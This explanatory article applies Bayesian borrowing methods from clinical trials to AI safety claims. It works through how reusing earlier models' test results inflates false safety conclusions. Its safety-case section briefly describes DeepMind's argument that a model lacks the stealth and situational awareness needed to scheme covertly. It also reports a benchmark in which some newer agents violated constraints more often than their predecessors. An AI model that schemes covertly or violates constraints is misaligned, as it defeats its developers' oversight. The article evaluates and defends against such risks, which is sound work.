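# Borrowing evidence from other AI models: Bayesian methods and the risk of false safety claims

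## Borrowed evidence, exchangeability and safety claims

In statistics, borrowing means using data from outside a study to strengthen its conclusion. When medical researchers cannot recruit enough patients, they borrow by adding results from earlier trials, or from trials in other groups of patients, to those of a new trial. Most of their methods are Bayesian, which means that the researchers express what they believed before the study as a probability distribution and revise it with the study's data. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, counted 218 published methods for applying results from one patient population to another, 184 of them Bayesian.

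AI developers do something similar, mostly without the formal statistics. A developer who wants to show that a new AI model is safe usually has test results from earlier models, and sometimes from other companies, and may count them as part of the evidence. The model that the borrowed evidence comes from is called the source model. In both fields, the reasoning depends on the old and new cases being alike in the respects that matter. Where they differ, borrowing can make a false conclusion more likely.

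### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines the parts of a Bayesian analysis in its draft guidance for drug companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The prior is the probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the study. The likelihood is the probability of getting the study's data for each value the quantity might have. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total probability is one gives the posterior, which expresses what the researchers know after the study.

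Suppose a developer runs 50 tests on a new model and counts 1 failure, meaning a run in which the model does something it should not do. The developer wants to estimate the failure rate θ, the share of failures in an endless run of such tests. For a given θ, the likelihood, which is the probability of one failure and 49 passes in a particular order, is θ(1 − θ)^49. A convenient prior for θ is the Beta(a, b) distribution. Its density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1), the same form as the likelihood, so multiplying the two only adds the exponents. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) gives the general rule that a Beta(a, b) prior followed by y events (here, failures) in n observations becomes a Beta(a + y, b + n − y) posterior. So a and b behave like counts of failures and passes from imaginary earlier tests. Their sum is the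 prior's effective sample size, the number of new observations that the prior is worth.

With no earlier evidence, the developer might choose Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior is then Beta(2, 50), with a mean of 3.8% and a 73% probability that the failure rate is below 5%. Suppose instead that an earlier model failed 2 of 200 such tests and the developer adds those counts to the prior at full weight. The prior becomes Beta(3, 199), and the same 50 tests lead to Beta(4, 248). The mean falls to 1.6%, and the probability of a rate below 5% rises to 99.9%.

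Both calculations use the same results from the new model, so their answers differ because of the weight of the prior. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the newly observed rate. Here the prior counts as 202 observations and there are 50 new tests, so the prior gets four-fifths of the weight, and nearly all of that comes from the earlier model.

### Control arms and small trials

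In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each patient to the new treatment or to a control arm, which gets a placebo or the usual care. Without a control arm, they could not separate the effect of the treatment from what would have happened anyway.

Filling both arms of a trial is hard when there are few patients. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that up to 36 million people in the European Union have one of more than 7,000 rare diseases, so many of these diseases have very few patients. When the patients are children, researchers also have an ethical duty to enrol as few as they can. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* (Jesse, Uschner and colleagues, 2026) adds long durations and high costs to these obstacles. The common remedy is to take control patients from earlier trials in the same disease, so that more of the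 new patients can receive the treatment. However, *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* notes that these historical controls can differ systematically from the patients in the new trial, for instance because usual care has improved or doctors now refer a different kind of patient.

### Exchangeability

Adding old counts to new ones makes sense only if it does not matter where each result came from. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) defines it as a judgement that the labels on the observations are uninformative. Formally, the joint probability p(x₁, …, xₙ) stays the same however the observations are reordered. If 1 stands for a failure and 0 for a pass, someone who judges three tests exchangeable gives the sequences 011, 101 and 110 the same probability. In the FDA's plain-language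 version, knowing the outcomes would not help someone guess the hidden labels.

Exchangeable results need not be independent. Someone who does not know how often a model fails will expect more failures after seeing several, but will still give every ordering of the same results the same probability. Poirier (2010) points out in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* that this dependence is what makes learning from experience possible.

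The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed around 1930 how much follows from this modest-looking symmetry. Take an endless sequence of yes-or-no results that a person judges exchangeable. De Finetti proved that this person must reason as if there were one fixed but unknown rate θ, as if each result came independently at that rate, and as if the person held a prior over what the rate is. For n tests with s failures:

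p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) p(θ) dθ

The single rate and the prior therefore follow from the judgement and are not extra assumptions. The theorem doesn't determine which prior to use; Bernardo stresses that it proves only that one exists. The developer in the example added 200 old tests to 50 new ones at full weight, which treated all 250 as one exchangeable sequence and so assumed that the two models have the same failure rate.

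Full exchangeability of that kind is rare, so researchers often settle for exchangeability after adjusting for known differences. Bernardo's example is a drug given at several doses to men and women from different ethnic groups. Few people would call all the responses exchangeable, but that judgement is often reasonable within one combination of dose, sex and ethnic group. The FDA describes the same approach for a cancer drug aimed at a particular molecule. Patients whose tumours carry the molecule should respond better, so they are not interchangeable with other patients. Once the statistical model includes that difference, and any others that researchers know to alter the drug's effect, it may be fair to treat the remaining differences as exchangeable.

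A looser judgement applies exchangeability to the groups' averages instead of the individual results. The averages may differ, but nobody can say beforehand which will be higher. In Bernardo's derivation, each group's estimate then moves part of the way towards the overall average. The group's own data have a weight of nσ₀² / (nσ₀² + σ²), where n is the number of observations in the group, σ² is the variance within groups and σ₀² is the variance between them. Smaller groups therefore borrow more, and all groups borrow less when their averages turn out to be far apart.

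Adjustment works only if the recorded characteristics capture everything that affects both a patient's outcome and which trial the patient was in. Jesse and colleagues write that they never expect all the assumptions behind it to hold in practice. A change in usual care affects a whole trial, so it can't be detected from facts about individual patients. The odds of getting the new drug can also matter, because they affect what patients expect. The old and new groups must also overlap, because there is no data to adjust with if some of the new patients resemble nobody in the source.

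### Why more data do not settle it

Poirier describes exchangeability as a restriction on a person's beliefs about the world, not a property of the world that a measurement could confirm. He quotes a statistics textbook by Gelman and colleagues: "In practice, ignorance implies exchangeability." This is awkward for safety claims because it seems to make pooling easiest to justify for whoever knows least. But a developer usually knows that it changed the training data, the size of the model or the tools the model can use, which gives it reason to doubt that the models' labels are uninformative.

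A larger source sample does not help either. Had the earlier model failed 20 of 2,000 tests instead of 2 of 200, the developer would know its true failure rate more precisely but would know no more about whether the new model shares that rate. Statisticians call the gap between the two true rates drift. *Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Extrapolation of Treatment Effects* (Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues, 2025) calls drift the key driver of bias when researchers borrow, though it measures the gap from the source study's estimate rather than from the true source value.

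New data can expose drift only if there are enough of them. Suppose the earlier model's true failure rate is 1% and the new model's is 4%. In 50 tests, the new model would still have about a 40% chance of showing one failure or none, a result compatible with a 1% rate. Borrowing is most tempting when samples are small, which is also when the data are least likely to show that it was a mistake. Much of the case for exchangeability therefore has to come from how the two sets of data were produced. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* recommends checking, before borrowing, whether past and current participants met the same entry criteria and had the same treatment methods.

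### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim is a statement that a system's risk stays within some limit in some setting. A safety case is the structured argument for such a claim. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators first formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries adopted them later. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into the claim, the evidence (such as test results) and the argument that connects them. Borrowed results are part of the evidence, while the assumption of exchangeability is part of the argument, where it is easy to leave unstated.

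AI safety cases rely unusually heavily on test results. An engineer can defend an aircraft engine by pointing to the design decisions that make failure unlikely, but developers of large AI models, as Lee and colleagues explain, discover what a model can do only after training it. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases therefore tend to call a system safe because its developer could not find problems with it at deployment, a justification they think no other safety-critical industry would accept. Whether or not that criticism is too harsh, this reliance on testing makes the source of the test results central to the case.

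A capability claim about an AI model concerns what it can do, for example that it cannot help a novice make a pathogen. A propensity claim concerns what the model tends to do, for example that it will not deceive its users even though it could. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction. Google DeepMind published a safety case based on capability for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that such harm would require both great stealth and an awareness by the model of its own situation, and its tests indicated that the model did not have both. This approach is attractive because it avoids the harder job of proving that the model's aims are good, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming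 Inability Safety Case* (2026) observes.

A claim about a model's capabilities may transfer to another model even when a claim about its behaviour does not. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports experiments in which systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in their performance on the same tasks. Matching scores on a capability test are therefore weak grounds for treating two models as exchangeable in their behaviour. The evidence from the source model may also be weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst possible.

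### Borrowing the comparison and borrowing the answer

When medical trials borrow data, they usually borrow control patients. The treatment effect is the difference between the treated and control arms, and only the control arm includes old data, so every result for the new treatment still comes from the current trial. An AI developer who cites an earlier model's low failure rate is typically borrowing data on the quantity the safety claim is about. There is often no comparison group, and the developer compares the failure rate with a fixed limit instead.

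Medicine has a closer parallel in extending adult results to children, where researchers borrow the treatment effect itself. Fauvel and colleagues report that statisticians understand this kind of borrowing less well than the borrowing of controls. In the real cases they assembled, adult results matched those in children in some cases but not others. The multiple sclerosis drug teriflunomide cut the rate of first relapses by 28% and 37% in two adult trials and by 34% in a trial with children. The children's trial was too small to rule out no effect by itself, so borrowing would have helped. Aprepitant, a drug against vomiting after surgery, raised the response rate by 8 percentage points in adults but by 3.4 in children. Botox was already approved for adults with a similar condition when a trial in 412 children with stiff leg muscles failed to show that it worked better than the control.

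The FDA warns that if researchers carry adult results over at full weight, the adult evidence alone will meet the usual criteria for success, and the children's results may hardly matter. Similarly, in the failure-rate example, the borrowed prior gives a 99.8% probability that the new model's failure rate is below 5% before anyone has tested the model. If the model then failed 5 of its 50 tests, a rate twice that limit, the posterior probability would still be about 94%.

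Some developers borrow evidence from earlier models without running any new tests. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it regards as dangerous. If a model stays under a threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will not reach the dangerous level either. The margin allows for some increase in capability between rounds. The reviewers worry that situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth also make a model more useful as a product, so the developer is working to increase them. This differs from extending adult medical results to children, where doctors have to ask how children differ but nobody is trying to increase the difference each year.

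## How borrowed data raise the chance of a false conclusion

A type I error is the conclusion that an effect exists, or that a system is safe, when this is false. Researchers usually design a trial so that a useless treatment has at most a 5% or 2.5% chance of passing. Power is the chance that a test supports a true claim. Borrowing is attractive because it can raise power without new patients or tests. But if the source differs from the new case, borrowing can also push the type I error rate far above its planned level. For simple designs, a short calculation gives the size of the increase.

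### Pooling old controls with new ones

Consider a randomised trial with n_t treated patients and n_c controls, in which a higher score means better health. The researchers add n_h historical controls from an earlier trial and analyse all the controls as one group. Suppose the historical controls do worse than the current ones by d on average. The pooled control average then falls short of the current controls' true mean by

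bias = d × n_h / (n_c + n_h)

A useless treatment leaves the treated patients at the same level as the current controls. They will therefore appear to do better than the pooled group, by the amount of the bias. The standard error of the comparison, which measures how much the estimated difference varies by chance, is

SE = σ √(1/n_t + 1/(n_c + n_h))

where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the researchers declare the treatment effective if the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Drift gives the treatment a head start of bias/SE, so

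type I error = 1 − Φ(1.645 − bias/SE)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Without drift, the formula gives 5%.

In a trial with 100 treated patients, 50 current controls and 150 historical controls, a drift of 0.2 between the old and new controls biases the estimate by 0.2 × 150/200 = 0.15 in the treatment's favor. With a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.122, so the bias is 1.22 standard errors. The type I error is then 1 − Φ(0.42), which means a treatment with no effect would pass about 34% of the time.

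More historical data make this worse:

| Historical controls | Bias | Standard error | Type I error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.173 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.141 | 17% |
| 150 | 0.15 | 0.122 | 34% |
| 450 | 0.18 | 0.110 | 50% |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.100 | 64% |

As the historical group grows, the estimate's standard error shrinks, but its bias rises towards the full drift of 0.2. The type I error rate also rises with drift. It is 92% with 150 historical controls and a drift of 0.5, and Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, show that it can approach 100%. They add that no fixed, stricter threshold can hold the rate down in such a trial, because it depends on the current controls' true mean, which is unknown.

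Drift in the other direction reduces power. Suppose the treatment improves scores by 0.4. The trial detects this 75% of the time without borrowing, and 95% of the time with 150 historical controls and no drift. But if the historical controls scored 0.2 higher than the current ones, the treatment looks less effective and power drops to 65%, which is worse than not borrowing. The type I error rate also falls, to 0.2%, but that doesn't help when the treatment works.

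### The narrow range where borrowing helps on both counts

These figures include chance variation in the historical results, as if the old trial were repeated along with the new one. Many statisticians instead treat the historical results as fixed, because they already exist when the new trial starts. With those results fixed and the historical average exactly 0.2 below the current controls' true mean, the error rate is 31% instead of 34%.

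With the historical data held fixed, borrowing also improves both error and power over a range of historical averages. In the example, if the historical average equals the current controls' true mean, the error drops to 2.9% and power rises to 97%. But the reduction in error is fragile and disappears once the historical average is more than about 0.04 below the true mean.

Viele, Berry and colleagues, in *Use of historical control data for assessing treatment effects in clinical trials*, consider a trial with 200 patients in each arm and a planned false positive rate of 2.5%, to which they add 100 historical controls, 65 of whom responded to treatment. Pooling has both a lower false positive rate and more power than analyzing the trial alone if the true response rate of the current controls is between about 61% and 67%, a range they call the "sweet spot". Pooling loses power below that range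 and raises the false positive rate above it, to close to 20% when the true response rate is 80%.

Dropping the control arm and testing the new treatment against a fixed rate of 65% amounts to borrowing an unlimited number of historical controls, because it treats the historical rate as known exactly. If the true control rate is 70%, just five points higher, the chance of a false conclusion exceeds 20%. Single-arm trials are common in medicine, though few people would describe them as an extreme form of borrowing.

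The pattern also appears when the outcome is survival time. In the simulations of *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates*, the new controls survived longer than the historical ones. As the weight of the historical controls increased, the type I error rate rose from 10.2% to 19.4%, and power also rose.

### The same effect in a safety claim

Developers can make the same mistake when they reason from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues describe a developer who infers that an updated language model is safe because two earlier versions ran safely in production for over a year and the update does at least as well on safety benchmarks. They classify this as inductive reasoning and warn that induction cannot guarantee future behaviour. Their example has no numbers, but with a few assumptions one can calculate how often such an inference would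 be wrong.

Suppose a source model had 0 failures in 1,000 tests. The developer gives the new model 300 tests and wants to claim that its failure rate is below 1%. Starting from a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, the developer calls the new model safe if the posterior probability of a failure rate below 1% exceeds 95%. A false safety claim, or type I error, occurs if the developer calls the model safe when its true failure rate is 1% or more.

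The figure of 300 tests is close to the minimum for a developer who borrows no data. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%. The number needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate, so with the same 5% limit, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests, and a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000. Kaur finds current benchmarks adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Developers are therefore likely to be most tempted to add an earlier model's tests when they assess the most serious harms.

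The developer can count the source tests in full or apply a discount, the fraction from 0 to 1 at which each borrowed observation counts. With a discount of a, the source adds 1,000a passes to the prior, which becomes Beta(1, 1 + 1,000a). If the new model then fails y of its 300 tests, the posterior is

Beta(1 + y, 301 + 1,000a − y)

A standard identity makes this easy to check. When the counts are whole numbers, the posterior probability of a rate below 1% equals the probability of getting more than y failures in 301 + 1,000a independent tests that each fail with probability 1%. For each discount, the developer can find the largest y that still gives more than 95%. The binomial distribution for 300 tests then gives the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer at any true failure rate:

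| Discount | Borrowed tests, as counted | Most failures allowed in 300 | Passes at a true rate of 1% | Passes at a true rate of 2% | Passes at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 1 | 19.8% | 1.7% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 3 | 64.7% | 15% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6 | 96.7% | 61% | nearly 100% |

The last column shows power, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% should pass. The two columns before it show false safety claims.

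Under full borrowing, the claim still meets the standard with 6 failures in 300 tests. The observed failure rate is 2%, twice the limit, but the posterior probability that the true rate is below 1% is 97.5%, because the combined data at full weight are 6 failures in 1,300 tests. A seventh failure would lower the probability to 94.7%, and the claim would no longer meet the standard. As in the earlier example with 50 tests, the source results can also meet the standard before any new test, here at any discount of about 0.3 or more.

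Most of the gain in power comes from a small amount of borrowing, but false claims keep rising as the borrowed data get more weight. Moving from no borrowing to a discount of 0.2 raises power from 74% to 96% and quadruples the rate of false claims. Moving from 0.5 to 1 adds almost no power, because a model that fails once in a thousand tests is already nearly certain to pass, yet it raises the rate of false claims from 65% to 97% when the true failure rate is 1%. The developer would not see this problem in the posterior probability, which rises with the borrowed weight.

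The 97% is the chance that the rule passes a model whose true rate is exactly 1%. The share of the developer's safety claims that are false also depends on how often new models are that bad. If nearly every successor is as safe as the source model, few claims will be false, whatever the discount, but a developer who relies on this needs some reason to believe that successors are that safe.

One comparison of successive models gives little support for assuming that a new model is as safe as its predecessor. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested models from nine product families against their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, including increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. Most of the changes are uncertain because there were only 40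 scenarios, but these two increases were too large to attribute to chance.

Here too, borrowing reduces power when the new model is safer than the source model. Suppose the source model had failed 10 of its 1,000 tests and the new model is ten times safer, with a true failure rate of 0.1%. Under full borrowing, even 300 clean tests would leave the posterior probability at 75%, so the new model could never pass. A developer would probably leave the old results out in that case. Developers are more likely to cite an earlier model when its record is good, and borrowing a good record produces false safety claims if the new model is worse.

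### Why strict error control removes the gain in power

In many common designs, neither requiring a higher posterior probability nor any other adjustment can bring false claims back under 5% and keep the extra power. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves that this holds for every method of borrowing. The safety example shows why.

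The source results are already known when the developer tests the new model, so only the number of failures in the 300 new tests can still vary. Any decision rule, however complex its use of the source data, is therefore equivalent to a list of failure counts at which the developer will call the model safe. With a beta prior, each additional failure lowers the posterior probability of safety, so the list runs from zero to some maximum, and the borrowed data affect only that maximum.

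If the model's true failure rate is 1%, it passes 4.9% of the time when no failures are allowed and 19.8% of the time when one is allowed. Keeping false claims within a 5% limit therefore means allowing no failures. The developer would have used the same rule without any source model, and its power is 74%. Under full borrowing, the developer could return to this rule by raising the required posterior probability from 95% to 99.998%, but the thousand borrowed tests would then have no effect on the decision.

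A more ingenious list does no better. Each failure count on the list adds some power and some risk of a false claim. The developer should want the counts that add the most power for the risk:

- Zero failures occur 74.1% of the time at a true rate of 0.1% and 4.9% of the time at 1%, which is 15 points of power for each point of risk.
- One failure occurs 22.2% and 14.9% of the time, or 1.5 points of power per point of risk.
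- Two failures give 0.15, and the ratio keeps falling by a factor of about ten with each further failure.

The most powerful rule with a 5% limit on false claims therefore starts by claiming safety whenever there are zero failures. This accounts for 4.9 percentage points of the limit. The developer could use the remaining 0.1 points by also claiming safety in a randomly chosen share of cases with one failure, but this would add at most 0.14 points of power. So no rule that keeps false claims at 5% can have more than about 74.2% power when the true failure rate is 0.1%.

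Testing the new model more does raise power. With 173 extra tests, for a total of 473, and one failure allowed, the chance of a false safety claim at a true failure rate of 1% stays just under 5%, and power at a true failure rate of 0.1% rises to 92%. A thousand borrowed tests could not achieve this.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues make the same argument for any design that has a uniformly most powerful test, meaning that no other test with the same error limit has more power at any value where the claim is true. A rule that borrows is still a rule about the new data, so it cannot have more power than that test either. Their example is a trial of a cancer drug in 40 children, in which a response rate of 20% or less would be uninteresting. Without borrowing, the researchers need 13 responders, and the type I error is 4.3%. Suppose 12 of 40 adults have already responded. Counting the adults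 at half weight reduces the number of children who must respond to 12 and raises the type I error from 4.3% to 8.8%. Raising the required posterior probability from 95% to 97% returns the number to 13, which removes both the additional error and the gain in power.

The proof also covers methods that borrow less when old and new results disagree, though many people expect these to be exempt. The new results determine how much such a method borrows, so it is still only a rule about the new data. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues test this with a deliberately strange method that borrows data from 100 adults only when the response rates in adults and children match exactly. Keeping its error rate under 5% produces a rule under which the drug counts as proven to work with 12 responders but not with 13, and which has much less power than the ordinary test.

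Some researchers openly accept a higher type I error rate in exchange for more power. The planners of TIGRIS, a trial of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis, explain in *Bayesian methods* that they will do this by using a favourable prior from an earlier trial. They expect critics to propose a 99% threshold instead of their 95% one. They answer that a stricter threshold would cancel the gain in power, so anyone who puts error control first has no reason to use the prior at all.

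The result also changes how to judge claims that a borrowing method is powerful. A borrowing test with an inflated error rate has an unfair advantage over an ordinary test held to the original limit. In Kopp-Schneider's 2025 talk at the European Medicines Agency, *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions*, an adaptive method has a worst-case error rate of 4.7%, where the planned level was 2.5%. Without any borrowed data, the ordinary test has 78% power at an error rate of 2.5% and 86% at 4.7%. In Fauvel and colleagues' simulations of six medical cases, borrowing generally raised both power and error. Once they matched the error rates, the differences in power were usually small, with occasional gains and some larger losses among the adaptive methods.

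### The conditions of the theorem

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues assume that a uniformly most powerful test exists. Such a test exists for one-sided questions about a single unknown in the most familiar settings, including a failure rate in a fixed number of independent trials and an average with a known standard deviation. One also exists for comparing two averages with the same known standard deviation. Many two-sided questions have no such test, but for these the argument still holds among unbiased tests, which are at least as likely to reject a false hypothesis as a true one.

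They also hold the borrowed data fixed. If the source results were still to come and both models had the same failure rate, the developer would be planning a single experiment with 1,300 tests. Allowing at most 6 failures in total would produce false claims 2.5% of the time at a true rate of 1% and give almost 100% power at 0.1%, so borrowing would both reduce false claims and increase power. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues accept this but note that the situation is rare in practice, since it amounts to running the two studies as one.

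Finally, error control has to be strict, meaning that the 5% limit must hold at every failure rate of 1% or more, even rates that the source results make look very unlikely. Borrowing can bring a real gain if researchers are willing to assume that the drift is below some bound, or to average the error over the values they find plausible. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2025) write in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* that no "perfect" mechanism improves matters everywhere. Whether regulators should insist on strict control is disputed, but anyone who relaxes it is relying on the two cases being similar.

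Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, object to holding the borrowed data fixed. They criticize the two-arm calculation by Calderazzo and colleagues, whose model gives historical and current controls the same true mean. They argue that fixing both that mean and a historical result far from it describes a situation the model excludes, so a poor error rate there is neither surprising nor necessarily worrying. Researchers who are concerned about drift should include it in the model, for example by giving the historical controls a separate mean.

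This is a fair criticism of how statisticians present the problem, and it matters for extreme cases. A source model with a true failure rate of 1% would almost never get through 1,000 tests without a failure. But modelling the drift explicitly does not remove the inflation. In the pooled-control example, the calculation that gave 34% already let the historical controls have their own mean and let their results vary by chance. Holding those results fixed gives 31%. In the safety example, suppose the source model has a true failure rate of 0.1% and the new model has a rate of 1%. Full borrowing then leads to a false safety claim 89% of the time if both sets of results vary by chance, compared with 97% if the source results are fixed at 0 failures in 1,000 tests.

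One way to use old data raises power and keeps the error under control. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints*, use data from past patients to train a model that predicts a patient's outcome from characteristics recorded before treatment. They then use the model to score every patient in the new trial, and adjust the comparison between the arms for those scores. The old outcomes never enter the comparison directly. Because random assignment balances the scores across the arms on average, the worst a poor prediction can do is fail to help, at least in trials large enough for the method's approximations to hold. A good prediction cuts the variance of the estimate by roughly the square of its correlation with the outcome, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by about a quarter.

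The method works because it uses the characteristics of each new patient, which the simpler test ignores. Its protection comes entirely from randomisation, which lets errors carried over from the source cancel between the arms. A developer who compares a single model's failure rate with a fixed limit has no randomised arms, so these errors do not cancel.

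## Methods that limit how much is borrowed

Without randomised arms to cancel the errors carried over from a source model, a developer can still limit those errors by borrowing less. A fixed discount is a crude way to do this, because the developer chooses it before seeing how the new model behaves. Statisticians have devised several alternatives, most of which borrow less when the new results disagree with the old ones, which is called prior-data conflict.

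The theorem of Kopp-Schneider and colleagues still applies to these methods, and each method sets a maximum number of failures the new model can have and still pass. This makes the methods easy to compare. In the earlier example, there were 0 failures in 1,000 source tests, the new model had 300 tests, and passing required a 95% probability that the failure rate was below 1%. The maximum was 0 failures without borrowing and 6 with full borrowing.

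### The power prior

The power prior takes the source data and a discount a between 0 and 1. It raises the likelihood of the source data to the power a and multiplies it by the prior p₀ that the developer held before seeing any data:

p(θ | source) ∝ L(θ | source)^a × p₀(θ)

With y₀ failures in n₀ source tests and a flat starting prior, the prior for the new model is Beta(1 + ay₀, 1 + a(n₀ − y₀)). This is the fixed discount used in the earlier calculations. Its weakness is that the discount a stays the same whether the new model fails once or thirty times.

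An obvious improvement is to treat the discount as unknown, give it its own prior and estimate it from the new data. The first version of this method multiplied the formula above by a prior for a. Ye, Han and colleagues, in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*, explain that this went wrong because the source data alone changed the distribution of a, before any new data came in. In the safety example, suppose the developer initially treats every discount as equally likely. After the source results, the density of a is proportional to 1/(1 + 1,000a), which puts half the probability on discounts below 0.03. The method has therefore discarded most of the source data before anyone has tested the new model.

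The first version also gives different answers to people with the same evidence. Suppose the source had failed 10 of its 1,000 tests, and one developer recorded the results in order while another recorded only the total. Their likelihoods would differ by a constant factor of about 2.6 × 10²³, the number of possible orders. In ordinary Bayesian analysis this constant cancels, but the first version raises it to the power a, so it changes with the discount and the two developers reach different conclusions.

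The normalised power prior corrects both faults by dividing by the integral of L(θ | source)^a p₀(θ) over θ. This keeps the developer's prior on the discount a unchanged until the new results arrive. The method then gives a joint posterior for the failure rate and the discount. With a flat prior on the discount, the developer in the example can still claim the new model is safe after one failure but not after two. The probability that the failure rate is below 1% is 98% after one failure and 92% after two. If the true failure rate is 1%, the developer makes a false safety claim 19.8% of the time, the same as with a fixed discount of 0.2.

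However, this method never borrows in full, even when old and new results agree perfectly. After 300 clean tests, the average discount in the example is only 0.59. This limit is reasonable because a single match between two sets of results could be a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that the two models are alike.

When there are several sources, each can have its own discount. *Modified Power Prior with Multiple Historical Trials for Binary Endpoints* (Banbeta, van Rosmalen and colleagues, 2019) compares independent discounts with discounts drawn from a shared distribution. If the discounts are independent, the analysis can drop one discrepant source and keep the others. If they come from a shared distribution, good agreement with one source also increases the weight of the rest. In the paper's simulations, linking the discounts led to more borrowing from comparable trials and could raise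 power.

### Test-then-pool

Test-then-pool starts with a significance test of whether the source and the new case differ. If the test finds a difference, researchers analyse the new data alone. Otherwise they pool both datasets at full weight.

In the safety example, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, gives a p-value of 0.053 if the new model fails twice and 0.012 if it fails three times. At the 5% level, the developer therefore pools the data after two failures and gets a 99.98% probability that the failure rate is below 1%. After a third failure, the developer stops pooling and the probability drops to 36%. Under this rule, the developer can claim safety with up to two failures, which leads to a false safety claim 42% of the time if the true rate is 1%.

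A stricter significance level makes this worse. At the 1% level, three failures no longer count as a significant difference, so the developer pools the data and makes false claims 65% of the time. The method assumes there is no difference unless the test finds evidence of one, and a small sample rarely provides that evidence.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so researchers pool only if the data show that the models' failure rates differ by less than a chosen margin. This is safer, but even if the new model has no failures in 300 tests, the developer can only just rule out a failure rate of 1%. With that many tests, the model could never qualify under a margin much tighter than one percentage point.

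### The commensurate prior

The commensurate prior gives the source and the new case separate true rates and models the gap between them. In its simplest form, the new rate follows a normal distribution centred on the source rate, with a variance v that has its own prior. If the source estimate has standard error s, the prior for the new rate has variance s² + v. Borrowing ranges from full pooling when v is zero to almost none when v is large. Fauvel and colleagues studied a version that also discounts the source data, with a discount that tends to fall as v grows.

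The method's weak point is v, which has to be estimated from a single gap when there is only one source and one new case. Even if both rates were known exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of such gaps would run from less than half the observed gap to about 32 times it. The prior for v therefore largely determines how much the method borrows.

### The meta-analytic-predictive prior and its ceiling

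The meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior extends this idea to several sources. It assumes that the true rates of the sources and the new case are exchangeable draws from one distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The method combines the results from each source with priors for μ and τ to predict the new case's rate, and this prediction serves as the prior for that rate.

The spread τ limits what the sources can be worth, however much data they contain. Suppose there are k sources, each tested so often that its true rate is known exactly:

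1. The average of the k rates estimates μ with variance τ²/k.
2. The new rate differs from μ with variance τ², so the prediction has variance τ² + τ²/k = τ²(1 + 1/k).
3. The average of m new tests has variance σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single result.
4. Setting σ²/m equal to the variance of the prediction gives the number of new tests that the sources are worth:

maximum effective sample size = σ² / (τ²(1 + 1/k))

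At a failure rate of 5%, σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If τ is 2 percentage points and there are five earlier models, the ceiling is 0.0475 / (0.0004 × 1.2), or about 99 tests. The ceiling would be about 59 tests with one earlier model and about 119 with an unlimited number.

Real sources quickly approach the ceiling. With τ known to be 2 points, five models with 200 tests each are worth 90 new tests. Running 1,000 tests on each model, 4,000 more in total, raises the value only to 97. A thousand tests are also worth more when spread over five models (90) than when they all come from one (56), provided the five are separate draws and not near-copies of each other.

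For a single source with n tests, Zhang, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2026), in *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors*, use a result that connects the MAP prior to the power prior. For normally distributed data and a known τ, the MAP prior is a power prior with the discount

a = 1 / (1 + 2nτ²/σ²)

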